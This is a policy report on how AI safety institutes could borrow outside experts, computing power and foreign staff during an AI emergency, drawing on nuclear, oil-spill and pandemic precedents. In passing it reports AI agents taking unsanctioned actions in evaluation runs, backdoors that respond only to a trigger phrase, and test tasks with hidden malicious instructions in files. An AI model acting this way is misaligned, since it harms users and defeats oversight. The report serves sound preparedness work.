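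Britain's nearest equivalent to the weapons laboratories is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists at Porton Down identified the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, and the prime minister named it in Parliament eight days after the attack. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon, AISI would need these scientists, and it could borrow them without an appointment process because they are public servants.

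AISI and Dstl are already partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.2 million. The other partners include GCHQ, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. In 2025 ministers pressed the Turing to focus on defence and national security, and its chief executive left during the dispute that followed. The new focus should make the Turing more useful in a crisis, if it keeps enough of its researchers.

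### The nuclear emergency teams

The best precedent for calling out laboratory staff is the US Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless they received $200,000. Scientists from the weapons laboratories rushed to a nearby airbase, but they missed flights, had trouble with their equipment and never reached the city. The threat was a hoax, but six months later the government created what is now NEST (NPR, *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders*, WGCU, 2024).

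The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) combines more than 20 specialised teams and programmes but has few staff of its own. Many members are volunteers or hold two roles (NNSA, 2024). A physical scientist at Los Alamos might do ordinary work all week while on call for a radiation accident. The regional radiological teams must be ready to leave within two hours during working hours and within four hours at other times, according to a NEST briefing (2026).

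These volunteers get plenty of practice. About once a week, a team goes out to an unexplained event or a local responder asks a question. In one case, a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park turned out to be the urine of someone who had recently had a medical scan. Teams also monitor planned events such as the Super Bowl. Regular practice is another reason to give members of an AI reserve small cases.

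Some NEST specialists work remotely. In 2008, physicists and chemists at the weapons laboratories were on call around the clock to interpret radiation readings sent from the field. They typically started within ten minutes and answered within an hour. Remote support would also suit AI work well, because an institute can send logs to a laboratory in seconds if both have a secure connection.

The rules governing NEST are probably more useful to an AI institute than the team itself. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order approved in August, requires each participating laboratory to identify and train its responders, keep them qualified, and be reachable 24 hours a day. One federal official, the NEST director, commands the responders from when they leave their home sites until they return, and is responsible for their safety and security. In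 an emergency the director can depart from departmental rules immediately, but must explain why in writing within 24 hours.

To address line managers' reluctance, the order also directs them to recognise the work in annual performance reviews and encourage staff to join. Accidents during a response don't count against the laboratory when the department assesses its contractor, which makes it easier to borrow the laboratory's best people.

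Under an Energy Department order, NEST's director may lend the team to other department missions if someone responsible for the mission asks and the team has skills nobody else in the department has, so CAISSI could not simply call on it. An AI attack on the power grid might qualify, but a malfunctioning chatbot would not. The department could write a similar order for its AI specialists that names CAISSI among the organizations that can request their help.

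### Scientists at the Deepwater Horizon spill

NEST members train for the emergencies they respond to. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the government had no equivalent team for a leaking well a mile under the sea. About three weeks later, Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in a small group of outside scientists and engineers, along with teams from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. Perhaps 200 laboratory staff eventually contributed, some at BP's offices in Houston and others from their own sites.

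Few of them had ever worked on a deepwater well, so at first they had to learn from the company they were meant to check. They were most useful when they could apply something they already knew. For example, they used gamma rays to see the positions of valves inside the failed blowout preventer, which nobody could open. After BP's attempt to plug the well with mud failed in late May, Chu's team intervened much more forcefully in BP's decisions.

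Their hardest problem was getting accurate information. Early official estimates put the leak at 5,000 barrels a day, but the government's final estimate was 62,000 at the start. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it knew about the flow. An institute that relies on a developer for figures, such as the number of copies of an agent still running, could be just as badly misled.

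BP closed a new cap on the well on 15 July, 87 days after the explosion. The pressure was lower than expected, which could have meant that oil was escaping underground, and officials considered reopening the well. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, worked overnight on a model of the reservoir and showed that the readings were consistent with an intact well, and the cap stayed shut. Hsieh was not from a national laboratory, but his work shows what an outside scientist can do with the right data and a precise question.

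### Britain's scientific advisers during COVID-19

Britain draws on academics through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government's chief scientific adviser brings together different experts for each emergency, and the group advises ministers but does not run the response. SAGE met over the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, two months before the first lockdown. It held 105 meetings in just over two years. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, started within days because a standing group of pandemic modellers already existed. Teams at several universities ran their own models on the same questions and then agreed a joint statement, which gave each team a chance to catch the others' mistakes.

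Working quickly did not help the advisers when their data were poor. In mid-March they thought cases were doubling every five to six days. A week later, with better figures, they estimated three to four days. Cases that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week, compared with a little over twofold if they double every six. Modellers complained for months about slow access to health service data.

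The academics received no fee for this. Many worked evenings and weekends on top of their university jobs, and some later described exhaustion and damage to their research careers. A few also received threats. In November 2025, the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended a register of willing experts and better support for those who serve.

Cost was at most a minor obstacle. Paying 30 academics £600 a day for two days a week over 13 weeks would cost AISI £468,000, about 0.7% of its annual budget. Universities could use some of the money to cover the academics' teaching, which would help more than paying a fee to someone with no free time.

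SAGE also met in secret at first. The government did not publish the members' names until 4 May 2020, more than three months after the first meeting, and released the first large set of minutes at the end of that month. By then The Guardian had reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings. Critics could not tell whether ministers were following the advice or shaping it. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, started a rival group that met in public.

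An AI emergency would give better reasons for secrecy, since a list of names could help a hostile state target the people on it. But AISI could promise in advance to publish within, say, 60 days who took part and what they advised, unless someone outside the institute approves an exception.

### How far this carries over to AI

Plutonium's behavior does not change, so a physicist on the nuclear teams who last trained two years ago is still useful. Laboratory volunteers for AI emergencies would need regular access to current models, which only the developers can provide, because the technology changes quickly.

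Laboratories are better suited to questions about the world outside the model than to working out why a frontier model acted as it did, which takes different skills. Their biologists can judge whether a model's recipe for a toxin would work, even if they have never trained a neural network. Their engineers study the grid, and Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) describes the department's work on finding the grid's weak points and modelling how critical systems depend on one another.

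University researchers are closer to that skill. Researchers at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, for example, study how to attack models, interpret them and prove things about their behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI points out that doctoral students and postdocs rarely hold the company shares that cause conflicts of interest. But academics are scattered across many departments, few have worked in an emergency, and students and postdocs move on often. Many also lack security clearances, access to closed models, or the computing power to run large open ones. During term, senior academics would also be busy teaching.

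The research centres that some American universities run for the Defense Department avoid several of these problems. Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, can take on long-term defence work without a new competition. CAISI would get help faster from one of these centres than from a professor's research group.

### What to agree beforehand

Laboratories and universities need to know who can assign work to their staff. For a laboratory, the easiest solution is a tasking order, a standing agreement with a cost ceiling that lets the institute's director send a one-page request. The request should state the question, the deadline and who will receive the answer. A university can't usually order a professor to drop her research, so its agreement should name volunteers and a head of department who has agreed to cover their teaching.

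Data access is likely to cause the longest delays. Developers could approve laboratory and university teams in advance and agree on what each team may see. AISI and Anthropic had to limit full transcripts of the July incident to a few researchers, so most outsiders should expect edited versions. The institute can prepare by having the teams practise on old, edited logs to find out how much they can still work out.

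Liability is easy to forget. If a university researcher advises a hospital to switch off an AI system and a patient dies as a result, she will want to know whether the government would pay for her legal defence. NEST's contractors can request protection against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", but an AI emergency might not qualify. American agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation without legal authority, so CAISSI's lawyers should settle the wording of any protection before anyone gives advice.

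The agreement should also cover researchers' regular salaries. A research grant normally pays a postdoc to work on a specific project, and the funder may object if she spends six weeks on something else. AISI could ask the main British research funders to agree in advance that emergency work pauses a grant without shortening it. Laboratories charge for their time by project, so having an account number on the first day matters more to them than a fee.

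Publication matters most to academics, whose next job may depend on it. An institute could let them publish their methods after a fixed delay, once it has removed sensitive details, while keeping the right to withhold specific facts. Without a deadline, a review can take so long that the paper loses its value. Laboratory scientists are used to such reviews, but they too will want credit for work that others might never see.

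### Dividing the work

| Task in a crisis | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a model's weapons advice would work | Laboratories | Cleared specialists and secure sites |
| Working out which systems a grid attack could reach | Laboratories | Existing models of infrastructure |
| Reading classified logs | Laboratories | Clearances, with help from someone who knows the model |
| Reproducing a fault in an open-weight model | Universities | Several teams can try at once, without clearances |
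| Checking the institute's statistics and reasoning | Universities | Independence and current research knowledge |
| Containing an agent in the first few hours | Neither | Needs the developer and the standing team |
| Explaining a closed model's training | Neither | Only the developer knows |
| Deciding whether to order a shutdown | Neither | A decision for officials |

Universities may be most useful for providing a second opinion. AISI could give the same edited logs to three groups, have them work separately for two days, and then compare their answers, much as the pandemic modellers did. Ministers can act with more confidence if all three groups identify the same fault, and if they disagree, the institute learns that its own explanation may be wrong while there is still time to change course.

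Each university or laboratory team needs someone at the institute to prepare the material, answer questions and read the result. If that takes four hours a day per team, three university teams and two laboratory teams would need 20 hours a day, or two people working ten-hour days. CAISSI has about seven technical staff free in a crisis, so it could manage five teams, but probably not fifteen. It should choose those five now and send each of them a small problem to solve this winter.

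## Obtaining computing power in an emergency

Institutes, laboratories and university teams all need chips to run the models they study. A large open-weight model may need a server with eight specialised chips just to answer one question, and a serious investigation could use hundreds of chips for days. AISI and CAISI both have some compute, but neither appears to have published a plan for getting much more at short notice. The main precedent is from March 2020, when supercomputer owners formed a group within about a week to help researchers study COVID-19.

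### What an institute would use the chips for

If the suspect model is open-weight, investigators can run it on a sealed network, repeat the same test hundreds of times, examine its internal activity while it runs, and retrain it to see whether a proposed fix holds. They may also need chips to search logs, because millions of lines are too many to read by hand in a weekend.

When AISI tests a closed model, it normally sends instructions over the internet, and the model runs on chips belonging to the developer or its cloud company. Giving AISI more chips would not speed up the model's responses. Developers also cap how many requests a customer can send per minute. An institute's agreement with a developer should therefore require the developer to lift that cap in an emergency and reserve enough of its own capacity for government tests.

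Some tasks need the developer's machines and staff as well. Only the developer can count how many copies of a closed model are running, rerun an incident with the exact version and settings that customers were using, or examine the model's internal activity. Institute staff could bring their own tests to the developer's offices and watch them run, but the developer would see every test.

### How many chip-hours a test takes

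AISI's July evaluation is a useful basis for an estimate. AI agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs, or about 8%. Those were closed models, but suppose an open-weight model had behaved the same way and AISI wanted to reproduce the fault on its own chips. If the fault occurs in a share p of runs, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

Runs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

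If investigators do the same number of runs after a repair and the fault doesn't appear, they can be 95% confident that it now occurs less often than p.

If each run lasts 24 hours, an eight-chip server can run eight agents at once, and a chip rents for $4 an hour, each run takes 24 chip-hours and costs $96.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips needed to finish in three days |
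|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of runs, as in July | 35 | 840 | $3,360 | 12 |
| 1% of runs | 300 | 7,200 | $28,800 | 100 |
| 0.1% of runs | 3,000 | 72,000 | $288,000 | 1,000 |

Showing that a rare fault is gone costs far more than reproducing a common one. If CAISSI divided its appropriation in IFP's proportions, it would have about $680,000 a year for compute, enough to run about 19 chips all year. The work in the last row of the table would use more than two-fifths of that money and require about fifty times CAISSI's usual number of chips for three days.

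The price and the length of a run are guesses, and a well-tuned server might run far more than eight agents at once. The formula also assumes that the fault appears at random. A backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase could go undetected in 3,000 runs if none of them included the phrase, however many chips the institute had.

### What the institutes can use now

The British government promised AISI priority on the national AI supercomputers when it founded the institute in 2023. It does not appear to have published how many chip-hours that means, or how much AISI spends on commercial cloud services. The largest supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so the biggest test in the table would use less than a fifth of them for three days.

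Other users already have claims on those chips. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes structured calls in which companies, universities and public bodies compete for time on merit, impact and fit with national priorities. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to a million chip-hours (University of Bristol, *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*), which is more than a week of the entire machine. In April, the London company Cosine received half a million chip-hours to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*).

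The system for allocating computing time is quick by academic standards. In slides on the national AI machines, Alam (2025) gives a target of "days to weeks" from idea to access, and describes a single portal through which officials can direct projects to Isambard-AI or to Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. In an emergency, AISI would need access within hours. The portal should make that technically possible, but someone must have the authority to pause a start-up's training run, even outside working hours.

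CAISI's arrangements for computing power are harder to establish. It has tested several Chinese open-weight models, so it can get at least a few servers. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the AI Action Plan gives CAISI a part in writing technical standards for high-security government data centres, but this role does not entitle it to use them.

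The United States has plenty of public computing power, but other organisations control it. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives computing time to researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions (GovCIO Media, *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*). The NSF launched a permanent operations centre for the resource this September (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*), and a bill in Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would write the resource into law. In a crisis, the resource would be most useful to the university teams that CAISSI asks for a second opinion, because it already serves university researchers.

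The Energy Department has three of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. It also leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' computers and data for AI-driven science. In his June memorandum on AI and national security, Trump told the department to also use the mission to develop AI for national security work. CAISSI would have to ask for time on these supercomputers, just as it has to ask for the laboratories' staff. It should also test its software on them first, because all three use AMD or Intel chips and most software for running AI models is designed with Nvidia chips in mind.

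In the same memorandum, the White House ordered a roadmap for giving the whole "national security enterprise" enough advanced computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and the budget director had until 3 September to write it with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The roadmap was to include high-security AI computing facilities and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for national security uses of AI. Such a facility would be well suited to investigating a stolen or dangerous model. The memorandum was not addressed to the Commerce Department, but its definition of the enterprise covers any agency that serves "a national security role". CAISI, which tests models for cyber and biological risks, could reasonably claim to qualify, and it needs to do so before the computing power is allocated to others.

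### The COVID-19 consortium

By early March 2020, many owners of large computers wanted to help with the pandemic, but they were working separately. The NSF had offered researchers time on its machines, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon each had their own schemes. Scientists had to work out whom to ask. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave them one place to apply.

*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account. Its writers helped to run the consortium, so they had reason to present it well, but they are frank about what went wrong.

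| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–12 March | IBM and others in supercomputing start to discuss a joint effort |
| 14–15 March | IBM shares the idea with Energy Department laboratories |
| 17 March | Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, takes it to Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer |
| 19 March | Organisers arrange to use an existing NSF system for proposals |
| 22 March | President Trump announces the consortium |
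| 24 March | The first proposal arrives |
| 26 March | The first project starts |
| 9 May | The hundredth proposal arrives |

The founding members were IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, two universities, NASA, the Energy Department, the NSF and the White House science office. They agreed to a short statement instead of signing a formal contract. Each member would provide computing and expertise free of charge, at its own risk, without liability to the others and without trying to influence them.

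Jake Taylor, the White House official who organised the government's side, thinks this was possible only because the people involved already trusted one another. In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* (2020), he recalls that his office had recently worked with most of them on a national computing strategy. He had also helped to build a similar consortium for quantum technology, which took three years.

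The organisers also used an existing system rather than building a new one. The NSF already had an online service that handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for supercomputer time, and its staff adapted it over a few days. Applicants wrote three pages on a project that could make a difference within six months. A committee of scientists judged the likely benefit, whether the method would work, whether the project needed a supercomputer, whether the team knew how to use one, and how much computing the project would take.

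A second committee, of people from the organisations that owned the computers, then matched each approved project to a machine. Applicants could ask for a system they already knew. Researchers still had to sign the owner's usual agreement and get an account. The organisers expected this to be slow, but the owners gave these requests priority, and it typically took only a day or two.

At launch, members of the American-led COVID-19 HPC Consortium offered more than 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Within months it had 43 members, including centres in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Sweden, and capacity had passed 600 petaflops. The consortium's *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* lists almost 50,000 graphics chips, the type most useful for AI. Britain supported the American effort and, as UKRI's *How high performance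 computing's power helped fight COVID-19* describes, also pooled machines at several universities through its research funding agency.

The committees reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. One team used the computers to search for drugs and identified three approved compounds that stopped live coronavirus from infecting cells. Two of them went into clinical trials. A group at Duke University simulated how patients with different lungs could share one ventilator, and applied for emergency authorisation to use the method. California's health department published another team's forecasts of hospital demand in each county on its website.

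Brase and colleagues themselves judged the immediate effect on the pandemic to be mixed. Basic research on the virus went well because those scientists already used supercomputers. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did worse because medical teams had less experience with such machines, privacy rules kept patient data out of reach, and the organisers had not involved the health and disaster agencies early enough. An AI institute could similarly obtain 1,000 chips but have no logs to analyse with them.

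The consortium could support only work that researchers would publish, because it had no contracts to protect confidential information. This probably kept some drug companies away. The consortium also lacked a shared accounting system, so the organisers had little data on how much computing each project used.

### What became of the planned reserve

Officials wanted to avoid improvising again, so in October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, set out a plan for a permanent version of the consortium. The plan, *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), draws on the consortium's experience and compares the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of commercial aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis.

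A small office would sign agreements with computer owners, write rules for switching the reserve on and off, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office would cost about $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. The reserve would also accept sensitive work that the consortium could not, such as cybersecurity and defence.

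Under the plan, the government would address the shortage of machines by paying for about 20% more capacity than a public computing centre needed. The centre could use the extra chips for its ordinary work, but in an emergency it would have to give up a much larger share of the whole machine. An agency that spends $100 million a year on computing would pay $20 million more. In comments to the government, Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that owners who had joined should not be able to refuse a request that matched an identified need.

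Three years later the reserve was still not operating. In August 2024 a federally funded research centre invited 20 experts, mostly from government, to work through two hypothetical emergencies, a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) found that the participants had not settled what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, and nobody wanted to activate the reserve for all of them or to leave it unused until another pandemic.

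The participants worried more about legal authority than about technology. Engineers could connect two agencies' systems fairly quickly if they gave it enough attention, but getting permission for one agency to share its computers with another could take months, even in a crisis, and might require a new law or a presidential order.

In March 2025 another workshop, organised by computing researchers, again found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve (*DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025)). NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still has a page for the reserve's pilot office, but the page lists no activity after that workshop and does not list the Commerce Department as a member. CAISSI should not include the reserve in its plans, but the pilot office's staff may know which agreements between agencies already exist.

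### Why an AI emergency would be harder

The consortium's members had the same aim and little to lose, but several of them would have a direct interest in an AI investigation. Google builds frontier models. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. If Anthropic's model had caused the emergency, Amazon might own both a large share of the company and the computers on which CAISSI was testing the model. Even if Amazon behaved properly, critics would ask what its staff could see. An institute should have agreements with at least two cloud companies, so that it can avoid using one with a stake in the case.

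Secrecy would also rule out much of what made the consortium quick. The consortium could send a project to any of its 43 members because the work was open. Investigators studying a stolen model that can design pathogens would want it on one machine with very few users. A public machine like Isambard-AI, which start-ups and universities share, would need a sealed-off section. AISI is familiar with this risk from its July incident.

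Chips may also be scarcer than they were in 2020. The consortium's computers were already in use then, and the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that diverting them delayed other research and put a heavy load on staff. But most of the displaced users were academics, who could wait. AI companies now reserve much of the newest capacity years ahead, and a cloud company that takes chips back from a customer may owe it compensation.

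An institute could start faster than the consortium because it would be the main user and would not need a committee to choose among 200 proposals. It could go straight to getting accounts on the host's machine. If those accounts already existed, it could start within hours.

### Reserving capacity in advance

The surest way to have chips in a crisis is to rent them all the time. At $4 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips would cost $35 million a year, three and a half times CAISSI's appropriation. Sixty-four chips would cost about $2.2 million a year, which AISI could afford but CAISSI probably could not. With 64 chips, staff could reproduce a common fault in about a day. They could use the chips for routine evaluations and stop that work when an emergency began.

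A standby contract would be cheaper. The institute would pay a cloud company a yearly fee, and the company would promise a set number of chips within, say, 12 hours at an agreed price. The company could meanwhile rent those chips to customers who accept possible interruptions in return for a lower price. Cloud companies already sell interruptible computing, so the main change would be to guarantee the government priority. The contract should also specify where the machines are, who can see what runs on them, and whether they can hold classified material.

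A priority clause in the agreements for the national supercomputers is probably better value for AISI, because the government has already paid for the machines. The clause could let AISI's director take up to 1,000 chips on Isambard-AI for three days, with a minister's approval for anything longer. Users who lost time would get it back afterwards. Long training runs normally save their progress at intervals, so an interrupted start-up might be delayed and lose a few hours of work, but not the whole run.

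In the mid-2000s, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built SPRUCE, a system that gave approved users "right-of-way" tokens for urgent supercomputing jobs such as storm forecasts. Each supercomputing centre decided in advance how much priority a token gave, from moving a job to the front of the queue to stopping other users' jobs. AISI could agree similar levels of priority with the centres in Bristol and Cambridge, and start-ups would know the rules before they accepted their million hours of computing time.

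The institute should test either arrangement before an emergency by loading a large open-weight model onto the borrowed machine and rerunning an old evaluation. Moving a model of about a terabyte takes time, and software that works on one cluster often fails on another.

### Compulsory powers

Governments can also order companies to help. Britain's broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, including rules for requisitioning property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. No government has used this part of the act, and ministers would have to show that existing law was not enough. AISI would find it hard to argue that ministers should seize a data centre when it could have signed a standby contract in advance.

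The American power is easier to use. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require a company to accept an order and fill it before other customers'. It used such orders during COVID-19 to get supplies to vaccine makers. The act probably extends to rented computing, because it covers services as well as goods and defines national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Cohen and Patel report that participants in the reserve's 2024 exercise listed the act among the relevant laws.

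The government pays the normal price for computing it orders under the act, so CAISSI would still need $288,000 for the largest test in the table. The act protects the company from claims by customers whose work it had to delay. That could make a cloud company more willing to cooperate, since it could tell those customers that it had no choice.

The act's priority power lets an institute get priority on orders for chips, but it much less clearly lets the government obtain a developer's model weights or logs. President Biden's 2023 order used a different part of the act to make developers report on the training of their largest models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer would probably challenge a demand for its weights in court, and the emergency might end before a judge ruled. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, so lawyers need to check which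 powers are in force.

CAISSI is unusually well placed to ask for a priority order for computing power, because its parent, the Commerce Department, runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services. Another department, most likely Homeland Security, would first have to certify that the work serves national defence. Under Commerce's rules for emergencies, the supplier may have as little as six hours to accept or reject the order. CAISSI could draft an order now for three days' use of 1,000 chips, agree the wording with both departments, and leave only the supplier's name and the date blank.

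## Sharing experts between national institutes

An institute can rent more chips in an emergency, but few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for other governments. AISI and CAISSI belong to an international network of ten institutes and government offices. Members have tested models together three times, but they have not announced any agreement to lend each other staff in a crisis. Nuclear and health agencies have had such arrangements since 2000.

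### The network since 2024

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. According to its mission statement (2024), its broad aim was to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions.

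After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members gave the group a narrower aim, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first best-practice guide, written for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists all ten members, including the US, and says they will next work on testing AI agents. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. It could help in a crisis, because institutes that keep logs the same way can read each other's more easily, but its advice is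 for ordinary testing.

### Three joint tests

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first test, a trial run on one model before the network's 2024 launch. American, British and Singaporean staff led it. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and members presented it in Paris in February 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine participants, which do not include the US.

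The US was also absent from the third test, on AI agents. Members met in Vancouver in July 2025 as the results began to come out, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in January 2026.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members translated 156 English tasks, such as handling a file that contained a hidden malicious instruction, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They also translated 132 simulated software tools into each language. Singapore then ran everything on its own system and sent the results to the other members for native speakers to grade.

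Translating the tools caused the most trouble. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed. Graders also disagreed about what counted as safe. Some tasks depended on whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name, and members had not always settled such questions before grading began.

Two other AI models graded the same results, and their verdicts differed from the human graders' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language. They generally differed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and both AI graders classed the request as harmless.

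The UK led the cybersecurity part and, with the EU AI Office and Australia, ran 119 hacking puzzles on two open models. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. All three testing teams first ran the same baseline to check that their systems matched. Even so, the instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file that agents had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, agents could not download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser.

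Members had about five months for the third test if they began preparing after the Paris meeting, and the write-up took another six. That would be much too slow in an emergency, but the test was research into methods and nobody was trying to be fast. Members can also reuse much of the work, including some 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated tools, and they now know which of these break.

The test also suggests some shortcuts. One institute can run everything while the others read the results, which avoids most mismatches between systems. In the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues found that ten attempts at each puzzle reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did, so partners could have halved the number of runs. Cutting runs would not work for a rare fault, which may take hundreds of runs to appear.

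### What members could lend one another

Test suites are the easiest thing to lend, because a partner can send code in minutes and nobody has to leave their job. No American took part in the third test, for example, but it used hacking puzzles in a version the US centre had written and put online.

Language skills are harder to find at short notice. If an AI agent were defrauding people in Kenya and India, AISI could run the model but might have nobody who could read its messages in Kiswahili or Telugu. AISI should not rely on a model to read them, given the AI graders' results. Members also know their own regions. Kenya, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, including phishing and impersonation.

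Partners in other time zones could take over the night shifts. In winter, nine-to-five working days in London, San Francisco and Singapore fit together exactly, with each office starting as another closes. A post that someone must fill at all hours still takes about five people, but each office supplies fewer than two of them:

People needed at each office = 56 hours a week ÷ 33 ≈ 1.7

CAISSI, with about seven technical staff free in a crisis, could fill one round-the-clock post alone or share four with two partners. Staff would have to stay a little late to hand over, and in summer there would be an hour's gap between San Francisco closing and Singapore opening. If Ottawa replaced San Francisco, the gap in winter would be three hours.

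Lending three specialists for four weeks would cost about $80,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person per year, which is less than 0.1% of AISI's annual budget. Their absence would be a bigger problem, because a fault in a widely used model would probably keep AISI busy too.

### Why lending is difficult

A developer that gives AISI access to a model has not agreed to let Canadian or Japanese officials test it. Like other outsiders, an analyst on loan from abroad would probably see only edited logs. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which is one reason they suit joint tests.

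Secret material is even harder to share. Clearance rules keep most foreigners from seeing it, and some of the network's ten members have no intelligence-sharing arrangements with each other. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about evaluations, but even it would withhold test questions on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to get past a model's safeguards, which are what a partner would most need in a crisis.

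One member, the EU's AI Office, is also a regulator, so a company might refuse to give AISI its logs if it thought the AI Office would obtain them and use them as evidence. An agreement could ban members from using shared information for enforcement, but the AI Office may be unable to promise that if the information reveals a danger to Europeans.

Members also have very unequal technical capacity. AISI has a large technical staff of its own, while Australia's government drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, for the second test. Small members would mostly borrow experts, and the large ones may wonder what they get in return. Language skills and night cover would be a fair exchange, but only if the small members can spare staff.

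National rivalry could make members slow to share bad news. CAISI, for example, also has to represent American interests abroad. A government might want to delay telling partners with rival companies about a fault in a domestic company's model.

Most frontier developers are American, but the US is the hardest member to plan around. Despite the halt to publication, CAISSI could share results privately. But its staff would need permission, and senior officials are reportedly moving to the White House, so a partner might not know whom to ask.

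### How the nuclear and health networks lend experts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Countries that have joined the treaty on nuclear assistance must tell the agency which experts and equipment they could lend, and they can do so through RANET. Under rules published by the IAEA (2018), an authorised national agency fills in a form listing what it can offer in eight fields, such as radiation surveys and medical support. The IAEA checks the form, and the country must update it at least every two years. Registering does not oblige a country to help. When the United Arab Emirates joined, Gulf Today (2024) reported that any help would first need national approval.

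A country that needs help sends a request through a secure website, or by fax or phone, at any hour. An IAEA officer checks the register, alerts countries with the right skills and passes on their offers. Everyone involved then signs an "assistance action plan", which names the team leaders and covers tasks, money, confidentiality and immunities. Remote support from a laboratory also needs a signed plan, but simple advice does not, so experts can give it while officials are still negotiating.

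The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), whose partners include universities and public health agencies. When health authorities ask for help, the WHO sends the request to a contact at every partner, and partners put forward suitable people. Britain keeps a standing team for this work, the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team. *GOARN Deployments* (Carmichael, 2021) counts 12 deployments through the network since 2017, including the deployment of three people to Ethiopia for four weeks.

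| | RANET | GOARN |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Governments | Technical institutions |
| Size | 43 countries in March 2024 | More than 310 institutions |
| Who pays | Lender sets terms in its offer; IAEA may cover the first costs | WHO pays travel and living costs, but usually no salary |
| Who insures the experts | The country lending them | WHO provides health and security cover |
| Use | 23 IAEA assistance missions, 2005–2020 | About 3,600 deployments, 2000–2024 |
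| Usual length | Set in each plan | Four to eight weeks |

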